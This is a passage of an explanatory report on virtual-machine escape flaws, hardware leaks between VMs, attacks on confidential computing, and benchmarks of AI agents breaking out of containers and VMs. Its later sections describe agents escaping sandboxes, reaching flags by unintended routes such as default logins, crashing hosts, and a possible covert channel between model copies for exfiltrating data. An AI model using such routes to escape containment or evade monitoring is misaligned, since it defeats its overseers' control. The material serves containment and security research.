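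The toolkit's back door communicated over a direct channel between guest and host, which is invisible to network firewalls and monitoring systems. Defenders would have to look for the back door on the ESXi host itself. Network logs alone are therefore not a reliable way to detect an escape from a virtual machine.

Patching has been slow. According to SecurityWeek, a scan by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks exposed systems, found over 30,000 ESXi servers reachable from the internet in January 2026 that might still have had the timing flaw. Versions before 7.0 no longer receive fixes. *2025 VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Groups*, a report by the incident-response firm Arete, describes ransomware groups using CVE-2025-22225 and says CISA had confirmed its use in active campaigns. Ordinary criminals had apparently obtained an exploit that once required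 a well-funded developer.

### Logging in to the hypervisor

Most criminals who want control of a company's virtual machines don't need an escape. Administrators manage ESXi servers through an interface, usually a central server called vCenter, that lets them copy, shut down or delete every virtual machine. An intruder with an administrator's password can do the same. In September 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV said it had attacked more than 100 ESXi hypervisors at the casino company MGM Resorts. The break-in reportedly began with a phone call to the IT help desk.

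Stolen passwords work on every version of the software, including fully patched ones, and cost far less than an exploit that works on 155 builds. They may not always be enough, since the intruders in the Huntress case already had a powerful Windows account but still used an escape, perhaps because that account gave them no access to the hypervisor. Keeping hypervisor passwords separate from the rest of the company's accounts would force more attackers to attempt an escape, which is harder than logging in.

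Even a minor flaw can be useful to an attacker who already has administrator access. Intruder's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026) describes an error in ESX, the current name for ESXi, that let an administrator perform certain actions without leaving a log entry. The flaw's severity score is only 2.7 out of 10, but CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws in October 2026.

The management software also has flaws, and Perez-Botero and colleagues found in 2013 that most public VMware vulnerability entries concerned network attacks on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026) describes how a suspected Chinese espionage group used a zero-day to get into a vCenter server. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server over the network become an administrator without a password. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) reports that the attacks began in early September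 and that Broadcom released a patch on 19 November. The group had first broken in through remote-support software. It then created a lasting administrator account and stole the keys that vCenter uses to certify users' identities, which let it forge logins and reach ESXi hosts and their virtual machines.

Trent adds that some of the servers already had the patch for a similar flaw from July. Five days after the November fix, Broadcom's *VMSA-2026-0011* (2026) announced another way past the password check in the same vCenter component. Several research teams had found it independently. The advisory covered 23 flaws, four of them critical. One of the four was in the virtual USB controller. The other three were in services that an attacker could reach over a network, including a flaw in ESX that let a stranger run code on the host, according to CESNET's *VMware fixes 23 vulnerabilities in its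 products*.

An attacker inside a virtual machine can use such flaws only if the machine has a network route to the management software. Most guests don't need this route, and an operator can block it with a firewall rule. The virtual disk and network card are harder to remove because the guest depends on them.

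## Escapes through the hypervisor core and the host kernel

Every guest also depends on the hypervisor's core, which no operator can remove. On most Linux servers the core is KVM, a part of the host's kernel. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undisclosed flaws, wrote that nearly all large cloud and hosting companies run on KVM, with Microsoft's Azure the main exception. An operator who replaces QEMU with a smaller emulator such as Firecracker still relies on KVM.

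### What the core does

KVM switches the processor between guest and host each time the guest makes a request that requires the host. KVM handles some of these requests itself and passes the rest to the emulator.

KVM also manages the guest's memory. The guest's kernel allocates memory as if it had a whole machine to itself, while KVM keeps tables that map the guest's addresses to the host's physical memory. A wrong entry in those tables could let the guest read or change memory that belongs to the host or another customer.

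The core's other main job is delivering interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and attend to a device, for example when data arrives from the network. KVM leaves most device emulation to QEMU or a similar program, but it handles interrupts inside the kernel for speed because they are so frequent.

Wilhelm considers this division wise because it keeps most of the complicated code out of the host's kernel. KVM exposes much less code to the guest than QEMU does in its normal configuration. A flaw in KVM is worse, though, because an operator can sandbox QEMU but not KVM. An attacker who takes over KVM has the full privileges of the host's kernel and can therefore control every other virtual machine on the server.

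Wilhelm gives two more reasons why attackers would value such a flaw. Newer emulators such as Firecracker are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors researchers found in older emulators, but this doesn't protect the KVM code they run on. The large cloud companies also probably don't run the public version of QEMU, so an exploit written for it may fail there. They have less reason to alter KVM, so an exploit that needs only KVM could work against several of them.

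### The first public case

When Wilhelm published this analysis in 2021, most known vulnerabilities in KVM systems, and all public exploits, involved QEMU and its devices. As far as Wilhelm knew, nobody had publicly described an escape from KVM that did not need a bug in the emulator.

The flaw Wilhelm used, CVE-2021-29657, was a timing error in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors. Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The host's hypervisor must intercept the guest's virtualization instructions, imitate their effects and keep its own records in step with the hardware, which is hard to get right. Wilhelm had already found flaws in the Intel version of this code. AMD's growing share of the server market made its version a more interesting target.

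Nested virtualization had long been a niche feature, but demand was growing, partly because newer versions of Windows use a hypervisor to protect the operating system. KVM enables it by default, so a malicious guest can reach all the code that supports it unless the administrator or the emulator turns it off.

The case proved that an escape through the core was possible, but few real systems were at risk. The flaw became exploitable only in kernel version 5.10. Wilhelm found it about five months later, and the developers fixed it at the end of March 2021. Even a specialist needed weeks to turn it into a working escape.

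### Three escapes in one summer

In the summer of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim, who had found Dirty Frag that spring, published three escapes through KVM within two months. All three exploited use-after-free bugs and required root access in the guest.

| | ITScape | Januscape | Zapscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kernel since | April 2024 | August 2010 | 2020 |
| Processors | ARM | Intel and AMD | Intel (some configurations) and AMD |
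| Needs nested virtualization | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fix merged into the main kernel | 5 June 2026 | 19 June 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Announced | 10 June 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Public demonstration | Proof of concept; accounts of the impact differ | Crashes the host | Creates a file on the host as root |

ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) was a flaw in the code that emulates an ARM component for routing interrupts. Although the component is an emulated device, KVM runs its code in the host kernel, so a successful attack compromises that kernel directly. *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)*, an advisory from the hosting-software company VirtFusion, describes Kim's work as the first published research on escaping from KVM on ARM. The attack requires precise timing and a guest with at least two virtual processors.

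Accounts of its severity differ. Simmons (2026), in *How to defend ARM64 cloud infrastructure from ITScape*, writes that the flaw lets an attacker run code in the host's kernel. Intruder's *CVE-2026-46316* says the same and notes that a proof of concept is public. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* lists the main impact as instability or denial of service. The stronger claim probably comes from Kim's own account, while Red Hat may have been describing the most likely result of an attack that is hard to time.

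Operators had no workaround for ITScape, because ARM guests need the faulty component. Debian 12 was safe only because its kernel was older than the faulty code. Red Hat had copied that code into its own older kernels, so they needed a fix. Red Hat says it released the one for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 on 2 July, three weeks after Kim's announcement. CIQ's *Mitigating ITScape (CVE-2026-46316 and CVE-2026-46317) on Rocky Linux 9 and 10 (arm64)* also covers a second flaw in KVM for ARM, which CIQ had already fixed in its own kernels while Red Hat still listed it as unfixed.

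Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a far older flaw. Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*, dates it to August 2010 and calls it the first publicly documented KVM escape to work on both Intel and AMD processors. The error was in KVM's shadow page tables. When a guest runs its own virtual machine, the inner machine's addresses need two translations, first into the outer guest's memory and then into the host's. KVM combines both translations in a shadow page table, which it must keep correct whenever the guest changes its own page tables.

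Cloud customers normally have root access in the machines they rent, so the main condition for an attack was a host that offered nested virtualization. Kim warned that someone who rented a single machine could crash the server for every other customer on it, or take it over, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*. Kim named Google's and Amazon's clouds as examples, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026). Not every machine in those clouds was necessarily exposed. The flaw does not affect customers of a provider that forbids nested virtualization, according to Arnold's (2026) post for Ubuntu users, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*.

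Januscape also threatened some computers that ran no virtual machines. On Red Hat's Linux any user can open KVM's interface, so an ordinary account could use the flaw to become root. Ordinary containers lack the permissions to start a virtual machine, as Arnold notes, but a privileged container may have them.

The code that Kim released for Januscape only crashes the host. Kim also described an exploit that runs commands on the host, but did not publish it. One forum discussion, *16-Year-Old Linux KVM Flaw Lets Guest VMs Escape to Host* (2026), advised readers to treat that claim as unconfirmed until a trusted source had verified it. Two days after the announcement, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google had paid Kim $250,000. The payment removes most of the doubt, because Google's rules reserve that sum for a full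 escape.

The fix for Januscape entered the main kernel on 19 June but did not reach the stable versions until 4 July, two days before Kim's announcement. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users of its cloud platform that Talos, the Linux version it runs on, had no corrected release yet. On 11 July Arnold still listed the fixes for all seven affected Ubuntu releases as pending. Until the updates arrived, operators could protect themselves by turning off nested virtualization, but this would break any work that needed it. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks as of 8 July.

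Kim reported Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) to the kernel's security team on 11 July, five days after announcing Januscape. It was another error in the shadow-table code, which Fikar's Czech news report *Zapscape* dates to 2020. According to The Hacker News (2026), an attack on an Intel machine, but not an AMD one, also needs the host to offer guests two particular memory settings.

This time Kim released a complete exploit. It lets an attacker who controls the guest's kernel create a file on the host as root, and it worked on an AMD machine running Linux 7.1.3. That version contained the Januscape fix, so an operator who had patched promptly in July was still exposed. Kim cautioned that the code was "not a weaponized exploit that runs immediately" in a cloud and that an attacker would have to adapt it to the host's configuration. The fix for this bug had been in the main kernel for 16 days when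 Kim published, but Debian's tracker still listed the kernels in its stable releases as vulnerable.

Operators who had already turned off nested virtualization were protected from guests using Januscape or Zapscape, regardless of when their suppliers released fixes. Some operators need nested virtualization, however. A company that runs microVMs inside a rented virtual machine, for example, needs a cloud provider that offers it.

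### Google's prize for breaking KVM

Google, whose cloud runs on KVM, pays outsiders to attack KVM through a programme called kvmCTF. CTF stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which players prove a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. When Google (2023) announced the programme, it planned to reward exploits for both known and new flaws. By the launch in June 2024, it had limited the rewards to exploits for new flaws, called zero-days (Google, *Virtual Escape; Real Reward*, 2024).

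Contestants book time on a real server that runs a single virtual machine. They log in to the guest and try to attack the host through a flaw in the host kernel's KVM code, so a bug in QEMU does not count. Google set these rewards at the launch:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any location in the host's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any location in the host's memory | $50,000 |
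| Writing to a limited range of the host's memory | $50,000 |
| Crashing or stalling the host | $20,000 |
| Reading a limited range of the host's memory | $10,000 |

For some of the lesser prizes, contestants can choose a host that runs a tool for detecting memory errors, which lets them prove they have found a flaw without building a full exploit. The crash that Kim demonstrated publicly with Januscape would have been worth $20,000 on this scale, less than a tenth of what Google paid for the private version.

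Contestants give Google the details of a flaw only after the kernel's developers have released a fix, so that Google doesn't learn about it before other companies that run KVM. The rule might also attract researchers who would otherwise be unwilling to tell one cloud company about an unpatched flaw.

The Januscape payment came two years after the programme opened and is the only well-documented one. It is unclear whether Google has paid any smaller rewards. The two-year wait could mean that KVM is hard to break, or that few people with the necessary skills had tried. The flaw already existed when the programme opened, which supports the second explanation at least in part.

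### Why so many at once

The three flaws entered the kernel in 2010, 2020 and 2024, so no single careless change explains why they surfaced together. The way people looked for them must have changed.

Most of the cluster is explained by one productive researcher, Kim, who found all three flaws. Kim's website lists 25 other flaws in the Linux kernel, with catalogue numbers going back to 2022, and 21 of them are the same class of error as the KVM flaws. A specialist in that class of error who turned to KVM could plausibly find several in a row, especially since Januscape and Zapscape were in the same small area of code.

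There is also good evidence that AI tools had become useful for this work. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, a type he had never found before. Theori also found Copy Fail with AI assistance, only months before Kim's announcements.

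It is not known whether Kim used AI. Ten of the kernel flaws on Kim's list have numbers from 2026, twice as many as in any earlier year, and the list also has seven 2026 flaws in other software. AI assistance could explain the increase, but so could more time for research, and the website does not mention AI tools. An AI agent has since used Januscape in a test, but that does not show how Kim found it.

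Part of the evidence for more searching in general is kvmCTF, which gave researchers a reason to study code that had attracted few public exploits. Kim entered Januscape in the contest, so the prize probably influenced at least one of the three discoveries. Other KVM flaws surfaced in 2026. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) describes a close relative of Januscape that also allowed an escape. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-63941* covers a less serious error in nested virtualization on ARM that could expose information. Researchers often check nearby code after somebody finds a serious flaw, so some of these discoveries may have led to others.

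Kim's productivity is therefore the best-supported explanation for the timing, though the prize probably contributed and AI may have too. Other researchers may keep finding flaws after Kim moves on to something else. In October, Paulos Yibelo published one called PwnEscape. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) places the flaw in the host kernel's network code rather than in KVM.

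## Leaks between virtual machines through shared hardware

Every escape described so far relied on a software mistake. Two virtual machines on one server can also leak data to each other when the hypervisor works as intended, because they share a processor and memory chips. These leaks let an attacker read data, but not change it or run code on the host.

### What virtual machines share

A processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, small memories that respond much faster than main memory. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own region of main memory, but it usually leaves the caches undivided. When one machine fills part of a cache, it pushes out data that another had stored there. The second machine then takes longer to read that data, and the delay reveals something about the first machine's activity. Main memory can leak in a similar way, since requests from different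 machines compete for the same chips.

When a program could continue in more than one way, the processor predicts which way it will go and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime may stay in the cache, where timing can reveal it. Attacks that exploit such discarded work are called transient execution attacks, and Spectre, made public in 2018, is the best known. The processor bases its predictions on code it ran earlier, so a malicious guest may be able to influence predictions about the host's code.

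The same cache can serve as a side channel, which leaks data through a virtual machine's ordinary work, or as a covert channel, which a program inside the machine uses to send data on purpose.

### A covert channel in Amazon's cloud

In *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues sent data between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud through the cache of an eight-core Intel Xeon E5-2670. The programs at each end needed no special privileges and shared no memory. They transferred 45.25 kilobytes per second without errors. At that speed, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 22 seconds to send, compared with nine days at 10 bits per second. The first cache channel built in a cloud transferred 0.2 bits per second.

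Noise gives some protection against such channels but is not a reliable defence, although some earlier researchers had assumed it would make them useless. Other programs constantly disturb the cache, and the hypervisor pauses the sender and receiver at different times, so some bits are lost and false ones are added. Maurice and colleagues borrowed error-handling methods from wireless networks, and their channel still carried 34.27 kilobytes per second without errors while a third virtual machine put the server under extreme load. However, if that load began before the two programs had made contact, they could not establish the channel at all.

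The experiment skipped the difficult step of getting both virtual machines onto the same server. The researchers rented a whole server and put both machines on it, citing other work on how an attacker can get a virtual machine onto a chosen victim's server. The processor is also more than a decade old now, so the exact rate is a poor guide to current hardware.

### Reading another customer's memory

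L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw in Intel processors that researchers discovered in January 2018, let a guest read data left in its core's fastest cache, including data belonging to the host or another customer. Cloud companies responded by clearing this cache before handing control to a guest and by preventing different customers from using the same core at the same time. The second measure wastes capacity whenever a customer doesn't need a whole core.

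*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a realistic attack of this kind on a commercial cloud. For years nobody had reported one, and many people had assumed that real servers were too noisy. The attack combined the old flaw with a weaker speculative error in the host's software, of a type so common and apparently harmless that developers had left many instances in place. On Google's cloud, it revealed which other customers were on the server and what programs they were running, according to VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the work. It also recovered a web server's private key from another virtual machine. Under noisy conditions, the whole attack took 15 hours on average.

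According to the group's VUSec disclosure report, the attack put customer data at direct risk on Google's cloud, but on Amazon's it weakened the system without exposing customers. Both companies patched their hypervisors, and Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest award from its cloud bug programme, according to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025).

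VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a malicious guest read data from the host by influencing the processor's predictions while the emulator QEMU runs there. On an AMD Zen 4 processor with an unmodified QEMU, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second and exposed disk-encryption keys, according to the abstract reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). At that rate, an attacker who knew where to look could copy a 256-bit key in one second, but a gigabyte would take about a year.

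Linux already had a defence against this type of attack, but it cleared the processor's predictions only when switching between processes. QEMU and its guest share a process, so QEMU could run with predictions the guest had influenced. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page, the fix clears the predictions only when QEMU is about to run again. The page lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected, and recommends a further setting for complete protection on cores that run two threads at once. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says existing mitigations are enough for Intel chips once Linux applies them properly.

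The ETH researchers found that the fix slowed the system very little in common use. The slowdown should be greater for guests that rely heavily on emulated devices, because they hand control to QEMU more often.

Such fixes close known leaks, but researchers keep finding others. VUSec's *Training Solo* read kernel memory on recent Intel processors at up to 17 kilobytes per second, over 500 times the VMScape rate. It also found two hardware flaws that reopened leaks between guests and from host to guest, which earlier defences were supposed to have stopped.

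### Encrypting memory against the host

Patches of this kind protect the host and its guests from a malicious guest, but they don't protect a guest from the host, which can normally read all of the guest's memory. A dishonest administrator could read it, as could an intruder who had escaped from another virtual machine.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the workload's memory with keys that the host's software can't obtain, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, describes the aim as shielding data even from the cloud provider. The processor can also sign a statement of what code it is running, a step called attestation, so customers can check the machine before sending it secrets.

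Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects selected parts of a program, which developers have to separate from the rest. Its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software needs few changes. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers similar protection on its graphics processors.

A company can encrypt its model weights on disk and while they cross a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls that computer could then copy them from memory. With confidential computing, the company would release the decryption key only to a machine that had passed attestation, which in principle would let it run a valuable model in somebody else's data centre. O'Neill and Hopkins, in a white paper for Intel, present the technology as a foundation for secure AI, though Intel has a commercial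 interest in that view. Most of the computation happens on graphics processors, so the protection has to cover them and their connection to the main processor.

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its server processors. Intel is concentrating on TDX instead. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that the forthcoming Diamond Rapids generation will still include SGX and that Intel will support existing systems into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Конец эпохи SGX*, attributes the decision mainly to the work of adapting programs to SGX and to the spread of TDX among cloud companies, including Microsoft and Google. The decision does not end confidential computing, and it was not a response to the attacks of 2025, one of which also broke TDX.

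### Attacks with a soldering iron

In autumn 2025, researchers published several attacks that placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities, used a board that cost less than 50 euros. The board behaved normally at first, then redirected some of the processor's memory requests. The attack defeated both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, as The Hacker News reported.

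TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended the threat to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Its circuit board only observed memory traffic, without altering it. Intel and AMD encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled text, which lets an observer gradually work out what some of the text means. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating-system kernel. Schneier quotes a news report that the attack takes three minutes. The equipment cost about $1,000, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

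The most damaging result for model weights was the theft of attestation keys, some of them from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's attestation check, which let them run AI workloads without protection, The Hacker News reported. A model owner who relied on that check could send the decryption key for the weights to a machine that anyone with administrator access could read.

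Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix for TEE.fail, SC Media reported. The manufacturers had also seemed unconcerned about Battering RAM because it required physical access, according to SecurityWeek. When a researcher claimed to have extracted an important SGX key from one of Intel's low-power chips, Intel (2026) replied in April 2026 that the researcher had physical access to the test systems and that the systems lacked current protections.

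Confidential computing is supposed to guard against the cloud provider, but the provider owns the hardware, and a chip maker can reasonably say that it can't protect against everyone who opens the case. The technology still helps against a remote intruder or an administrator who can log in but can't enter the server room, and most data centres let far more people log in than enter that room. It offers much weaker protection against a provider, or a government with power over one, that is willing to tamper with its own machines.

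Software attacks have also defeated these protections. Unmitigated Risk lists several, along with HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. Security against well-resourced thieves therefore has to include control of the building and its staff.

### What an agent could use

Battering RAM and TEE.fail require someone to install a circuit board, which an agent in a sandbox can't do, so they matter for guarding model weights but hardly at all for containing an agent. Confidential computing protects the workload from the host, so it doesn't contain an agent. If an operator ran an agent inside a protected virtual machine, the host could no longer inspect the agent's memory for signs of misbehaviour.

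Leaks between virtual machines are more relevant because an attacker needs only permission to run code. SC Media's *Public clouds threatened by old vulnerabilities* reports that the *Rain* researchers thought such flaws posed little threat to regular users, but that cloud companies were different because they sell "remote code execution as a service". An operator who lets agents write and run their own programs is in the same position as these companies. A stolen password or key could also give an agent access to a system it could not otherwise enter.

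It is unclear whether current agents could carry out such an attack. Marchand and colleagues left hardware leaks out of their escape tests. An attack that takes 15 hours on average would usually fail in a sandbox that the operator deletes after an hour. The model's weights are normally on a different machine from the sandbox, so a shared cache can't expose them.

A covert channel needs a cooperating program in another virtual machine on the same server. This is more plausible for AI agents than for most software, since an operator may run many copies of one model side by side. If one copy had internet access and another did not, the second could in theory pass data out through the first, and no firewall would record the transfer between them. Maurice and colleagues measured a rate of tens of kilobytes per second, which is ample for passwords and documents, but a terabyte of weights would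 take more than eight months to send at that rate.

After that experiment, The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) remarked that renting a whole server suddenly looked much better than sharing one. Renting a whole server does remove the danger from other customers, but the researchers had run both of their virtual machines on a dedicated server. An operator who runs agents and confidential work together on a dedicated server is therefore still exposed to the leak. VMScape would remain a concern even with a single guest if the host held secrets that the guest should not see.

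Separating workloads within the server helps less. Giving each virtual machine its own cores stops leaks through hardware that belongs to one core, but all the cores of a processor often share its largest cache. Putting the virtual machines on separate processors avoids sharing that cache, but Maurice and colleagues cite a channel through main memory that works between processors. It carried 51 kilobytes per second between virtual machines, with errors in 4.1% of the bits.

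For the most sensitive work, the agent's virtual machine should therefore be the only one on its server, and the host should hold no valuable secrets. This is expensive if the agent uses only a fraction of the hardware. A cheaper option is to share the server only among sandboxes that have the same permissions and hold no data that must be kept from one another, so that a leak between them reveals nothing an agent wasn't already allowed to see.

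## Tests of whether AI agents can escape

People found and exploited nearly all the flaws described so far. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI agents could do the same when told to escape. The agents broke out of deliberately weakened containers and one ordinary virtual machine, but the agent that attacked a microVM only crashed the host.

### Eighteen weakened containers

Researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026. Each of its 18 tasks uses a container to which they added a known weakness. Four tasks involve orchestration software, eight involve the container's settings or the software that starts it, and six involve the kernel. The weaknesses include Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and two of the runc flaws.

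The agent gets a command line inside the container, usually with root access there, but no search tool. It is told that it has to escape but not which weakness is present. The text it must retrieve is on the container's host, which is a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from the physical computer.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 according to how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need. The easiest tasks take less than ten minutes, and the hardest take one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and most disagreements were by one level.

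Each model attempted every task five times. In the original tests, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models with a limit of 100 million.

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None |
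| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |

The percentages for the four newer models are based on how many of each model's 90 runs failed. The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro may be too high, because errors in OpenAI's service cut short 11 of its runs and the failure count may omit some of those runs.

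The large models in the original group usually solved the easy tasks. The published rates imply that Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 30 of its runs at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each succeeded in 40% of their runs. No model in that group solved any of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5. Success rates rose steadily as models used more tokens. Many runs cost only about $1, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

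Finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5. Its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it what to look for. GPT-5 gained little from the same help except in short runs.

GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but its behaviour suggests that it scored low because it stopped trying. It quit before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and in nearly half of all its runs it wrote something resembling a refusal, often asking for proof of authorisation. The Claude models of the time kept working until they reached the limit. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't escape, since a differently worded prompt or a little more training might keep it working.

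Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a few weeks after the benchmark came out. The model solved all 18 tasks at least once. The updated paper compares this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, although its main results for Opus 4.5 report 49%, the share of all runs that succeeded. The 56% is probably the share of tasks Opus 4.5 solved at least once, since 10 out of 18 would give that figure, but the paper calls it a share of runs and does not show the calculation.

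Mythos Preview could also use 40 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5, so the comparison exaggerates how much better the model itself was. Mythos Preview still clearly outperformed the other new models, which had the same token limit as it did.

In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed the sandbox with its own exploit and could no longer issue commands. It might have solved some of those tasks otherwise. Marchand and colleagues count the crashes as failures because in a real deployment a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. Across the newer models, 18 of 75 crashes took down the whole virtual machine, usually after an attack on the kernel. Any other containers running on that machine would have gone down too.

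### Routes the testers had not planned

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models reached the hidden text in four ways that bypassed the intended weakness. Two used the virtual machine software's known default login details, and the other two exploited an easier flaw in the same outdated kernel. The researchers closed each route, then read through successful runs to look for more.

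*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that when testing hacking skills, the test environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a carefully checked encryption library and the test runs on an average Linux system, breaking out and reading the answers may be easier than solving the task. A tester who looks only at scores might then credit the model with a skill it never used.

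SandboxEscapeBench's results also depend on the 18 weaknesses being present. A container without the configuration mistakes, on a fully updated machine, would have none of them, so solving every task does not mean that Mythos Preview could escape from it. Flaws like Copy Fail can still leave such a machine exposed for a while.

### An ordinary virtual machine

Dinaburg ran a less formal test of a stronger barrier in August 2026. Dinaburg had GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model that Trail of Bits had received early access to, try to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The virtual machine ran on QEMU and KVM on a personal Linux computer with an AMD processor, and was the kind Dinaburg would normally use as a sandbox.

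Dinaburg counts three escapes, but one of these only crashed the host. The agent had written its own exploit for Januscape, the KVM flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier, and about an hour into the test the exploit misfired and froze the computer. Dinaburg is sure it would have worked after some revision, which is plausible but untested.

Dinaburg then installed the newest kernel available for Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. This time the agent escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. The agent combined a flaw that had a CVE number with a bug that libslirp's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. Debian 12 still shipped a version of libslirp that contained both.

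For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from the latest source code and left out features that the virtual machine didn't need. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours and escaped by chaining four flaws in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. Three were zero-days when it found them. Kernel developers had already fixed the fourth, but Debian had not included the fix because nobody had recognised that it affected security.

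Three of the agent's other approaches failed. It found a way to attack the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can open, blocked access to the file the agent needed. It also found a memory error in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine ran without a display. It then tried to read the host's memory through hardware leaks that affect shared processors, but it could not get reliable data, even though Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against these leaks.

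The test involved one tester and one computer, which limits how far the result applies to a commercial cloud. The agent also started on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected the virtual machine to crash. From the host, it could have examined the exact software it was attacking, whereas an agent confined to the guest would have had to infer its details. Dinaburg accepted that the agent might cheat and planned to check the final exploit.

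The agent also had more chances than a real attacker would get. Dinaburg's main job during the test was restarting the computer whenever the agent froze it. A cloud company would presumably investigate if its server kept freezing while the same customer was using it.

Despite these limits, the last round is the strongest public evidence that an agent can escape an ordinary virtual machine using flaws it found itself. Dinaburg concludes that a standard virtual machine is no longer enough to contain a model with advanced hacking skills.

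The agent did not escape from Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software. It froze the host again by exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel that its developers had already fixed. Dinaburg does not say how long this attempt lasted and thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. One failed attempt of unknown length can't show that Firecracker is safe, but it suggests that the smaller target was harder for the same agent.

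Some researchers still treat virtual machines as reliable. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a November paper on cheating in tests of coding agents, acknowledges that agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, but assumes that defenders will patch such bugs through programmes like OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which uses AI agents to find and fix flaws. Such programmes would not have protected Dinaburg's computer from the flaws that developers had already fixed but Debian had not.

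A second reported escape is harder to assess. According to *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*, a brief SC Media UK story based on another outlet's report, researchers at Accomplish AI enabled Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to break out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac through a kernel flaw. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, about six weeks before the story appeared, so an updated system would not have had it.

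The flaw let a program gain higher privileges in Linux, which a Mac does not run, so it probably gave the agent control of only the Linux guest. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict the agent's access to folders suggests that the agent reached the Mac through files the two systems shared. In that case, the researchers showed the danger of sharing folders too broadly more than a weakness in the virtual machine software.

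### A flaw in memory-safe software

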